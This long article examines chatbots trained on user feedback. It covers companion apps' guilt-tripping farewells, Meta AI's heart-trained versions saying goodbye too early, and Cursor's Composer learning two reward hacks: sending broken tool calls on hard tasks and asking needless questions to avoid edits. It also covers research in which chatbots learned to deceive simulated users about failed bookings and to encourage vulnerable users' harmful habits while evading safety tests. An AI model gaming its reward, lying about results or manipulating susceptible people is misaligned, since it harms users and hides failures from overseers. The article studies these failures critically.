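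Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra messages. In 250 conversations the researchers examined that had continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely, as they might with a person. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

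Under Chai's labelling rule, all those angry or polite replies would count in the chatbot's favour. Retention might correct some of this, because people resent obvious pressure. In a last experiment, 1,137 people read one exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell and 74 after a reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm. But it was 43 after the "one more thing" reply, so the most effective tactic caused no detectable increase in people's stated likelihood of leaving. These were stated intentions about an imaginary app, and real users might tire of the trick.

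De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps behave this way because of training, instructions from developers or a side effect of fine-tuning. Users also write many of the characters on Character.ai, so some of the clinginess may come from them. Of the five apps that gave manipulative replies, Chai did so least often, despite its documented history of training for engagement. This is evidence against the idea that such training always produces guilt trips.

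### Companion apps in 2026

Neither the audit nor Chai's papers reveal how the company trains its current models. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) gives more detail about what keeps people talking to chatbots in general. The rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. It was over 50 per cent longer after a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience.

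The analysis allowed for how far into the conversation each message came, but it cannot show that the messages caused people to stay. Users who are already attached may both invite romance and talk for longer. A reward model that predicts replies could learn to favour declarations of love even if they don't make people stay, because long conversations contain more of them.

Heavy use also seems to persist. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people twice and found that, among the 439 who completed the second survey, more intensive use at the start predicted more intensive use later. It also found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. This too is a correlation, and people may turn to chatbots because their social lives are shrinking.

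However, De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which companion chatbots reduced loneliness. A chatbot could relieve loneliness in the short term and still reduce the time users spend with friends over a year. Legislators have already passed statutes on companion chatbots, although this question remains unsettled. A company that already runs month-long A/B tests could help settle it by adding a few survey questions about loneliness and time spent with friends.

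## Meta AI's training for heart reactions

While Chai rewarded answers that kept people talking, Meta tried rewarding answers that people marked with a heart, and its chatbot began to say goodbye too soon. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training versions of Meta AI, the company's general-purpose chatbot, on these reactions and testing them on the public. Companies rarely publish live experiments of this kind, and this paper reports both the gains and the drawbacks.

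### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues thought that paid raters, who follow a company's guidelines, were a poor guide to what ordinary users value. They wanted a signal from users that was plentiful, clearly good or bad, and related to long-term satisfaction. They admit that choosing such a signal often begins with "vibes". Meta AI's users can press and hold an answer to react with a heart. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages get one, but the service is so large that this still provides plenty of data.

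To compare possible signals, the team checked which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, allowing for how many prompts and image requests each had made that first day. A first-day heart ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8 per cent better odds of staying. For thumbs-up the odds were 5 per cent better, and for thumbs-down 7 per cent worse. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 8 per cent better odds would raise a 30 per cent chance of staying to about 31.6 per cent.

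The link between hearts and return visits is only a correlation. People who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often, in which case earning more hearts would not make users return more often. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) offers a better test, which is to check whether changes that raised the proxy in past experiments also raised the long-term outcome. Meta was well placed to run this test because it had A/B tested ten earlier versions of its chatbot. Han and colleagues used those A/B tests to check their predictions of hearts, but they do not report whether the versions that earned more hearts also kept more users.

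Even if hearts caused people to stay, the effect would be tiny. The most successful version in the experiment raised hearts from 0.1 to 0.128 per cent of messages. The paper does not define the heart ratio, but if it means hearts per message, that increase would improve the odds of staying by about 0.02 per cent. Any noticeable effect on retention would have to come from the change in the chatbot's manner. Spotify's *When Proxy Metrics Break* similarly warns against relying on "likes", since a proxy is reliable only if it captures nearly all of a change's effect on the real goal.

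### Predicting a heart

The team trained a reward model on a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's answer and a label s, which was 1 if the answer got a heart and 0 if it did not. A million ordinary messages would have included only about 1,000 hearts, so the team raised the number to 100,000. The reward model was a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It estimated the probability p of a heart, and training made this quantity small on average:

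−[ s · log p + (1 − s) · log(1 − p) ]

The quantity shrinks as p approaches 1 if the answer got a heart, and as p approaches 0 if it did not. The formula therefore treats a missing heart as a negative rating, although users leave nearly all answers unmarked, including good ones.

The model predicted hearts well. It scored an answer that had received a heart above one that had not about 85 per cent of the time. Its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts in the ten earlier A/B tests.

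But the data had only one answer for each conversation. When a paid rater compares two answers to the same prompt, the earlier conversation cannot explain why the rater prefers one. A heart might be for the answer, for an earlier answer or for a pleasant chat. To test whether this mattered, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired ratings and randomly discarded one answer from each pair. A reward model trained on the rest was only about 3 per cent less accurate. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the labels still came from raters who had compared two answers. Answers in pleasant conversations were therefore no more likely than others to be labelled good, but they probably are more likely to receive hearts.

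### The live test

Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each round, the chatbot wrote four candidate answers to a prompt, a reward model picked one, and the chatbot trained on it, with a KL penalty to limit drift. All three versions used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness, as predicted by a reward model trained on raters' comparisons, and 0.3 for safety, and differed only in the weight on hearts. Meta then randomly assigned users to a version and counted hearts on at least a million prompts for each.

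| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions | normal | about half | about half |

Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with the moderate version and 28 per cent with the aggressive one. The first figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 1 per cent to about 19 per cent. That interval is probably too narrow. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned whole users to each version, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. The 28 per cent gain is much more certain, with an interval of about 19 to 37 per cent.

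The paper puts the loss of helpfulness at 4 per cent for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the aggressive one, but these percentages mean little because only differences between scores matter in this kind of reward model. By the same formula that turned a one-point difference into a 73 per cent preference, a rater would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52 per cent of the time, and to the aggressive version's about 56 per cent. The loss per answer is modest, but it is an average over all the answers, and Meta gained 280 more hearts per million. The paper's introduction claims more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which its figures do not support.

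### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

The early goodbyes probably developed like this:

1. A user gets what they came for and says thanks. The chatbot replies with a warm goodbye, and the user gives that last message a heart.
2. This happens often enough that, in the training data, messages containing "bye" are twice as likely as the average message to have a heart.
3. The reward model learns to give farewells a high score.
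4. When the chatbot writes four candidate answers, the one that closes the conversation warmly now has an advantage. Training makes such answers more common.
5. The chatbot starts saying goodbye to people who are not leaving.

In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied, "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." Another user typed gibberish several times and got a goodbye each time. Han and colleagues found that repeated goodbyes were most common when the prompt was unclear.

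The correlation between goodbyes and hearts was real, but good conversations probably caused both. Adding a goodbye to an unfinished conversation does not make it a good one. Meta could have tested whether goodbyes themselves lead users to give hearts by showing half of the users a farewell at a given point in a conversation and the other half a follow-up question.

The published figures suggest that the goodbyes added few hearts. The aggressive version produced about 20,800 more messages containing "bye" per million than the baseline did. If each of these was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, they would have added about 21 hearts to the total. The other 260 or so additional hearts must have come from something else, most likely the chatbot's tone. Its answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed.

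This failure differs from the one Gao and colleagues measured, in which the reward model's score kept rising while the judge's score fell. In Meta's test, users were the judges, and they were still giving more hearts. The reward model had learned what it was supposed to, but hearts were a poor measure of a good answer.

Meta's results list visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one did not repeat its goodbyes. That seems generous to the moderate version, which used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and asked half as many follow-up questions. The goodbye to a user who had just said hello also comes from a comparison of the moderate version with the baseline.

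### What hearts missed

People seldom give a heart to a chatbot that turns down their request, even when it is right to do so. The reward model therefore sometimes gave proper refusals a low score, a bias that *WildReward* also found in users' written replies. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the misleading examples with a small safety classifier, but this made little difference. They kept the examples and relied on the safety reward to compensate, but both heart-trained versions still broke safety rules more often than the baseline, though they also wrongly refused slightly fewer harmless requests.

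The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Someone who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, so a heart can only show that the answer seemed right. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone and style. But the model scored whole answers, so nothing in the training limited its effect to tone and style.

Among the ten most common uses of the chatbot, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Some people in these conversations will be lonely or upset and may find it hard to tell a comforting answer from a good one, so training on approval can be especially risky for them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports that models trained on simulated users learned manipulation even when only 2 per cent of those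 users were vulnerable to it.

### Can better weights fix it?

Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying several weights, and they thought the moderate version struck a healthy balance. The simplest way to combine two rewards is to add them:

total = 0.7 · helpfulness + w · hearts

In an invented example, a useful answer scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for hearts, while a warm farewell scores 0.8 for both. The useful answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64 when w, the weight on hearts, is 0.1, but the farewell wins by 0.80 to 0.76 when w is 0.3. The weight at which the winner changes is different for every prompt. If two answers are equally helpful, even the smallest weight on hearts makes the one with the higher hearts score win.

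Meta's arrangement gave less protection than this sum, because each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts. On the prompts scored by the heart reward model, only the KL penalty discouraged farewells that scored well.

Later experiments suggest that a weight that is safe in one training setup may fail in another. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve maths problems and added a second, deliberately flawed reward for answers below zero. In a small model, every weight they tried for this reward, from 0.1 to 0.5, eventually made almost all answers negative, and lower weights only delayed this. In a larger model, a weight of 0.1 was safe for this reward but failed when the second reward was for brevity. Meta's moderate setting might also fail with a different model or a longer training run.

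Another option is to adjust the weights during training. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* by giving more weight to whichever reward is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. On three sets of maths problems, one model averaged 61 per cent accuracy with this method and 38 per cent with fixed equal weights. The method could backfire with hearts, which are so rare that they would probably always seem to lag. It would then push harder for them unless the designers rescaled the scores or gave hearts a lower starting priority.

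### Hearts only for helpful answers

Han and colleagues also proposed counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high, but they left this for future work. Li and colleagues tested something close to it, again on problems with checkable answers:

reward = P · (1 + λ · A) / (1 + λ)

P is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A is 1 if the answer also meets the secondary goal, such as brevity, and λ sets how much that goal counts. When λ is 1, a wrong answer scores 0 even if it is short, a long correct answer scores 0.5, and a short correct answer scores 1.

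One model trained this way solved 58 per cent of problems within four attempts, compared with 63 per cent when trained on correctness alone, and its answers were 44 per cent shorter. When the two rewards were simply added together, it solved 22 per cent. A standard method that treats one goal as a constraint did no better than adding the rewards, so the details of Meta's proposed constraint would matter.

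The result supports Han and colleagues' idea, with the large reservation that a helpfulness score is itself a prediction that training can exploit, whereas a program can check a maths answer. A strict helpfulness test should stop the chatbot from saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello, but it would do less to prevent flattering answers that raters also like.

*CharacterFlywheel* reports that another team at Meta, which works on the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, experimented with a model that predicted hearts but kept only the models that predicted a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes. The thumbs-up model had similar faults. Users tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and the team linked this to the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025. Users also gave more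 thumbs-ups to final answers than to clarifying questions, so the model came to favour wordy answers over asking what the user meant. Partly because of these faults, the team used the model only to help rank candidate answers.

The same team found that correcting the reward model may not be enough. They removed all emojis from the text the model scored, but the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of earlier turns. Hiding the word "bye" from Meta's heart model might fail for the same reason.

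### Learning from what users write

Users can explain what was wrong with an answer in a written reply, but not by giving or withholding a heart. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used the length and sentiment of people's next messages to judge a chatbot. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) goes further and trains on the content of users' follow-ups and on their earlier conversations. It reports clear improvements over strong alternatives, but it used a fixed set of data, so it does not show what happens when a chatbot keeps learning from the people it is influencing.

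Written feedback is also more common than hearts. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges, *WildReward* found criticism of the previous answer in about 17 per cent of users' next messages. However, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that training on the content of such feedback helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Written feedback is promising for correcting specific mistakes but unproven as a replacement for paid raters.

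### Consent, welfare and what happened next

In a two-sentence note on compliance, Han and colleagues say that an internal review board judged the study to pose minimal risk and that they analysed conversations without identifying details under the service's terms. They do not say whether users knew about the test, whether they could decline, or whether any were children.

Meta's A/B test changed how a chatbot talked to people about their relationships, and two of the three versions did worse on Meta's own safety measure. Companies seldom ask permission before A/B tests, and few people would expect them to for a new button colour, but this change was more serious. The board may have had good reasons to call the risk minimal, but Meta should have published them.

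The paper does not report whether users felt better or worse, or how many people kept using each version, although retention was one of the reasons for choosing hearts. Meta had assigned users at random, so it could have compared retention between versions. Han and colleagues mention retention and trust only as signals to explore in future.

As with other sincere votes, the designer, here Meta, is responsible for what the chatbot learned from these hearts. The team deserves credit for reading the conversations and publishing the goodbyes alongside the gain in hearts, because anyone looking at hearts alone would have picked the aggressive version. The paper does not say whether Meta kept any of the tested versions in service.

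## Cursor's assistant and the bad marks it learned to avoid

Programmers either keep code or get rid of it, which gives a company a firmer measure than hearts. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, uses these reactions to train Composer, an assistant that reads and edits files, runs commands and searches a project for the user. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the training in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* and disclosed two reward hacks in which Composer had learned to avoid bad marks without writing better code.

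### A new version every five hours

Developers normally train coding models in simulation. They copy a software project into a sealed environment, give the model a task there and score the result. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large system of this kind. But users are much harder to simulate than computers, as Jackson and colleagues point out, so the company also trains Composer on the reactions of real ones:

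1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).
2. Cursor converts these responses into reward signals.
3. Training adjusts the model's parameters.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including one that Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions, to check that it has not become clearly worse.
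5. If it passes, users get it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This keeps the feedback relevant, because reactions to an older version may concern behaviour that has since changed. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on outdated feedback would raise the risk of over-optimisation.

Cursor does not publish the full list of user reactions that count towards Composer's reward. Part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes, and the company's A/B tests measure whether those edits stay in the codebase and whether the user's next message expresses dissatisfaction. In tests of Composer 1.5, edits persisted 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 per cent and waiting time fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor reported these figures without sample sizes or margins of error, and nobody outside the company appears to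 have checked them.

The share of edits users keep can also rise while Composer does less useful work. Suppose it makes 800 edits and users keep 640, or 80 per cent. It then stops making the 200 riskiest edits, of which users would have kept 100. Now it makes 600 edits and users keep 540. The share rises to 90 per cent, but users get 100 fewer edits they wanted. One of Composer's hacks could have had this effect, so Cursor should have reported the number of edits alongside the share.

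### Broken tool calls

Composer acts by sending tool calls, which are commands in a fixed format that do things like open a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, which probably seemed like routine data cleaning. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer then learned to send an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because it would never receive a negative reward for one.

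Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, values that *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also uses. If p is the chance of success, an attempt is worth on average

p · (+1) + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

A discarded broken call has no effect on the score, so it is worth 0. A valid attempt with probability p of success has an expected score of 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half, so the broken call is the better option. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. If each one counts as a failure, a valid attempt scores 2p higher on average, so it is better on any task the model has some chance of completing.

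| Chance of success | Valid attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |

The threshold can differ from one half. Many training algorithms subtract the average reward of a batch, so only better-than-average results count in the model's favour. If attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time, the average reward is 0.6 and the expected value of an attempt is 2p − 1.6. A discarded example still counts as zero, so a broken call is the better option on any task with less than an 80 per cent chance of success. The threshold under such a scheme rises as the model improves. Cursor has not said whether its live training works this way.

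Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick and broke the calls "deliberately". Their post gives no evidence of intention, and the model could learn this behavior without it. The model only has to respond differently to tasks with features that tend to accompany failure.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, explains that in a long task, one broken tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward, even when it counts against the model. The company therefore added a more targeted correction. It inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, where the mistake occurred and sees how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model towards those probabilities without the hint.

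### How discarded examples spread

Because Cursor discarded the broken calls, training never rewarded them directly. They could still become more common, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 100 per cent, so when one response becomes less likely, others become more likely.

Suppose that on one type of hard task Composer makes a valid attempt 90 per cent of the time, sends a broken call 2 per cent of the time and does something else 8 per cent of the time. Most of the valid attempts fail, so training makes them less likely. If valid attempts fall to 80 per cent and the other two kinds of response grow in proportion, broken calls rise to 4 per cent. When valid attempts fall to 50 per cent, broken calls reach 10 per cent. If the third kind of response also gets bad marks, broken calls increase even more.

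*ExPO* (2025) gives the mathematics for a simplified model in which each response has its own independent score. Lowering one response's score makes every other response more likely, by an amount proportional to that other response's original probability times the original probability of the lowered one. A very rare response therefore gains little at first. In real models the scores are not independent, because one set of parameters produces all the responses.

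On easy tasks the opposite happens, as successful attempts become more likely and replace the broken calls. The model ends up breaking its calls mainly on hard tasks, which looks deliberate to an observer.

Discarding other kinds of failure may have similar effects. Some developers leave answers out of training if they exceed a maximum length. Cursor cites a study by Du and colleagues in which this made answers lengthen too quickly, perhaps because answers over the limit were not penalized. Other teams had mixed results. In small trials, Cursor saw no benefit from excluding over-long answers, and it kept them in its data.

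### Questions instead of edits

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it could not get a bad mark for code it had not written.

Composer is often right to ask a question, because programmers' requests can be terse and Cursor wants it to ask when one is ambiguous. But Jackson and colleagues write that "the incentive never reverses". However rarely Composer edited, asking was still safer than making a risky edit. They report that editing rates would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, but have not published the new one.

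The remedy for broken calls would not work here, because counting every question as a failure would teach Composer never to ask. Cursor could instead score a question by what happens afterwards. Let p be the chance of success without asking, q the chance after the user has answered, and c a small penalty for the interruption. The expected score is then 2q − 1 − c for asking and 2p − 1 for not asking, so asking is better only if q − p is greater than c/2.

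With c at 0.2, Composer should ask a question only if the answer would raise the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. It should ask about a vague request if an answer would raise the chance from 40 to 80 per cent, but start work on a clear, difficult request if an answer would raise it only from 40 to 42 per cent. But some users will leave without answering, and those conversations have no outcome to score. If Cursor discarded them, unhelpful questions would again carry no penalty.

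Developers can test for both kinds of mistake. Cursor checks how Composer 2 handles ambiguous prompts and, separately, whether it edits code when the user has only asked a question.

### Autocomplete, where silence is useful

Sometimes the designer wants the model to have an option that costs nothing. Cursor's autocomplete tool, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains that wrong suggestions are distracting and that sometimes no model could know what the user will do next. In his simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion is worth

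0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive when p is above 25 per cent, which is the threshold Jain wanted. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of being accepted is worth 0.15. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the suggestion is worth −0.15, so the model does better by staying silent. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

According to Jain, the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, assuming they gave the model as many opportunities to make them. Unwanted suggestions fell by about 21 for every 100 suggestions the old model made. These are also the company's own figures, but they describe a better result than a higher acceptance rate alone would.

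Tab receives zero reward when it suggests nothing, as Composer does when it makes a broken call, but the broken call hurts the user more. Someone who is typing has not asked for a suggestion and loses little without one, while someone who asked Composer to fix a bug still has the bug. Cursor also chose Tab's zero deliberately, knowing what threshold it would produce, whereas the zero for broken calls was a side effect of how it cleaned its data.

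Acceptance rates are only a proxy for usefulness. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing heavily on them could favour many short, simple suggestions in its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub therefore also began counting the characters that users accept and keep.

The designer also has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an imitation of Cursor's method, built outside the company, in which the software records a rejection if the user does not press Tab within 10 seconds. It would therefore record a rejection even if a careful programmer read a good suggestion for 12 seconds and then accepted it.

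### Do real users make hacks harder to hide?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder for the model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users "are less forgiving", so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but reward hacking happens when the reward does not capture what users want.

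Cursor's two examples give the claim little support, because the post does not credit users with exposing either hack. Broken calls presumably annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding those examples, along with any complaints attached to them. It caught the excessive questions through its own monitoring.

The claim is more convincing for faults that users notice quickly. Composer receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is often long enough for a user to discover that a program crashes or a button does nothing, but usually too short to discover a security hole or a muddled design that will make changes difficult later. Code that skips a security check, like the code the attacker's votes favoured in *LLM Hypnosis*, can run normally, so a user may keep it and the edit will count as a success. Jackson and colleagues mention models that split code into artificially small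 functions to improve a complexity score, and a programmer in a hurry might keep that code too.

Users may even like an assistant's faulty behavior, such as falsely telling them that a failed booking went through. Meta's users gave more hearts to the version of its chatbot that said "bye" too often, so the company would not have spotted the problem from their reactions.

Companies therefore need checks that do not depend on complaints. In simulated tasks, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild deleted features. In one task, it recovered part of the missing code's definition from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it needed. Cursor found these workarounds with AI-based monitoring tools, without relying on user complaints.

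Frequent releases also call for comparisons over longer periods. Suppose each version raises the odds of a broken call on hard tasks by 5 per cent. A test against the previous version could easily miss this. But over 34 versions, about a week's worth at full speed, the odds would rise more than fivefold. Comparing each version with one from a month earlier would reveal the change. Cursor could also have counted the examples it was discarding, since more broken calls would have increased that count.

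Cursor is responsible for both hacks because it wrote the reward, decided which data to discard and ran the editor. Its users reacted honestly and could not see which of their reactions counted. The company deserves credit for disclosing the hacks, although it did not say in its post how long they lasted or how many people they affected. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, as Cursor (2026) announced, and the editor became Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceX now shares the duty to check what the model learns from the reward.

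## Simulated users and the models that learned to manipulate them

Programmers can at least run the code that Cursor's assistant gives them, but someone who asks a chatbot about an addiction may give a thumbs-up to the answer they hoped for and discover the harm much later. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns from such votes in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users because a trial on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. The chatbots learned feedback gaming, which means getting good ratings by manipulating or deceiving users. In one experiment, only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, and the chatbot learned to mislead them while treating the rest properly.

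### A loop of ratings and retraining

The researchers mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters that had already had safety training. Each round had four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to thousands of simulated users. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations in advance, so no situation comes up twice in a run.
2. A language model playing the user rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
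3. The program gives a thumbs-up to the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and a thumbs-down to the worst-rated sixteenth, and ignores the rest.
4. The chatbot trains on these votes by Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the main method in *LLM Hypnosis*. The next round starts with the updated chatbot.

The rounds continued until ratings stopped rising. The researchers then examined the highest-rated version, because a company would probably choose that one.

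The third step can quickly make a rare kind of answer common. Suppose users want approval for a bad idea, and 1 per cent of the chatbot's replies give it. Only a sixteenth of conversations get a thumbs-up, so if those replies always get the best ratings, they will make up 16 per cent of the thumbs-up. The chatbot can therefore start to approve bad ideas more often without an attacker or a harmful example written by somebody else.

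### What the chatbots learned

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as gambling, drug use or theft | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Bookings | The booking tool always fails, and the user cannot see the error | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had failed, or talk the user out of booking |
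| Risky actions | The user is wondering whether to try something, such as smoking | Play down the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved acceptably in almost every conversation. The exceptions were some conversations about risky actions and some about politics, in which it tended to agree too readily. Harmful behaviour spread within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from her workplace. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her it was proud of her.

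The simulated travellers gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted that a booking had failed, so lying raised its reward. A real traveller would eventually find out that the booking had failed, but only after their rating had counted towards the reward.

The setting with risky actions is the least realistic. After each reply, a second model estimated how likely the user was to take the action, and the simulation assumed that users who took it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot could therefore raise its reward by changing what simulated users did, as well as by pleasing them.

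Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. An earlier version of the experiment, in which they trained only on the best-rated conversations, produced similar behaviour, though more slowly and less reliably. The effect is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model or to KTO.

### Two susceptible users in a hundred

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. That is plausible for the failed bookings, where nobody can see the error, but not for therapy, where many people would value an honest warning. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Susceptible users rated encouragement highly, and the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot also received notes on each user, much like the memory feature of a commercial chatbot. The notes described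 susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while still giving proper advice to the vast majority. It gave the susceptible users about as many harmful answers as when they made up a much larger share.

The chatbot could also identify susceptible users by a detail unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up test with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the notes on them differed only in a favourite colour. Susceptible users might have a lucky red armband, for example, while the others might keep a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned to tell them apart by colour, and did so faster than it had with descriptions of gullible people. The researchers suspect that describing someone as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful,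 so it takes longer to learn that harmful answers are rewarded.

Another test removed the notes and gave both kinds of user the same opening message, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It made more mistakes, but 75 per cent of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20 per cent of those with other users.

An invented example shows why training favours this behaviour and why an average rating hides it. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 users are susceptible, and that users rate three versions of a chatbot like this:

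| Version | Rating from 20 susceptible users | Rating from 980 others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

The third version has the highest average score. A company that looked only at the average would see a small improvement, and an A/B test large enough to detect it would support releasing that version. A random sample of 100 conversations would include, on average, only two with susceptible users.

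The same figures suggest a limit on targeting. When the chatbot is unsure which kind of user it has, encouragement earns the higher expected rating only if the probability that the user is susceptible is above 6/11, or about 55 per cent. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a clue would have to be about 59 times as common among them as among other users to raise the probability that far. The notes in the experiment were that informative, but a single message from a real person usually isn't. This may protect small groups, though months of stored conversations would weaken the protection.

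In an online summary of the paper, the researchers argue that the number of susceptible users in the data probably matters more than their share. A model can talk about Paris even if less than 5 per cent of its training text is about the city. Souly and colleagues' results on poisoned documents are consistent with this. If the argument is right, a company with more users faces a greater risk, because even a tiny minority would supply plenty of examples.

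Standard safety tests also missed the problem. The researchers used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test adds the user's guess to quiz questions to see whether the model defers to it. The toxicity test has the model finish incomplete sentences. Scores changed little even when every user in training was susceptible, and did not change when only 2 per cent were. This is unsurprising, because none of the tests includes a gullible user who wants permission to gamble.

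### Adding safety data

As a first remedy, the researchers mixed examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. The examples came from two public preference datasets, one of them from Anthropic, and made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. Harmful behaviour fell slightly in some settings, but the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful habits in therapy conversations.

The safety data did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a company that used the data could end up with a harmful model that appeared safer. The harm probably persists because general examples of good behaviour do not contradict the chatbot's special rule for susceptible users. The chatbot can follow the safety data in most conversations and still act to win votes from susceptible users.

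### Filtering with a judge

The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge that removed harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. The researchers tried giving the judge a general instruction to look for harm, giving it a longer list of principles, and having it score conversations from 1 to 5, with everything above 2 removed. They also tried keeping the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best everywhere, and the failures had two causes.

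In the therapy and politics conversations, the judge recognised most of the harmful ones, but the chatbot learned from those that passed. If the judge removes answers with a harm score above 2, for example, and the remaining answers that score 1.9 get better ratings than those that score 1.2, training makes the chatbot's next answers a little more harmful on average. The judge then removes more of them, but the more harmful of the remaining answers still get better ratings, so training keeps pushing the chatbot in the same direction. By the end of the therapy experiment, the judge was rejecting almost every conversation.

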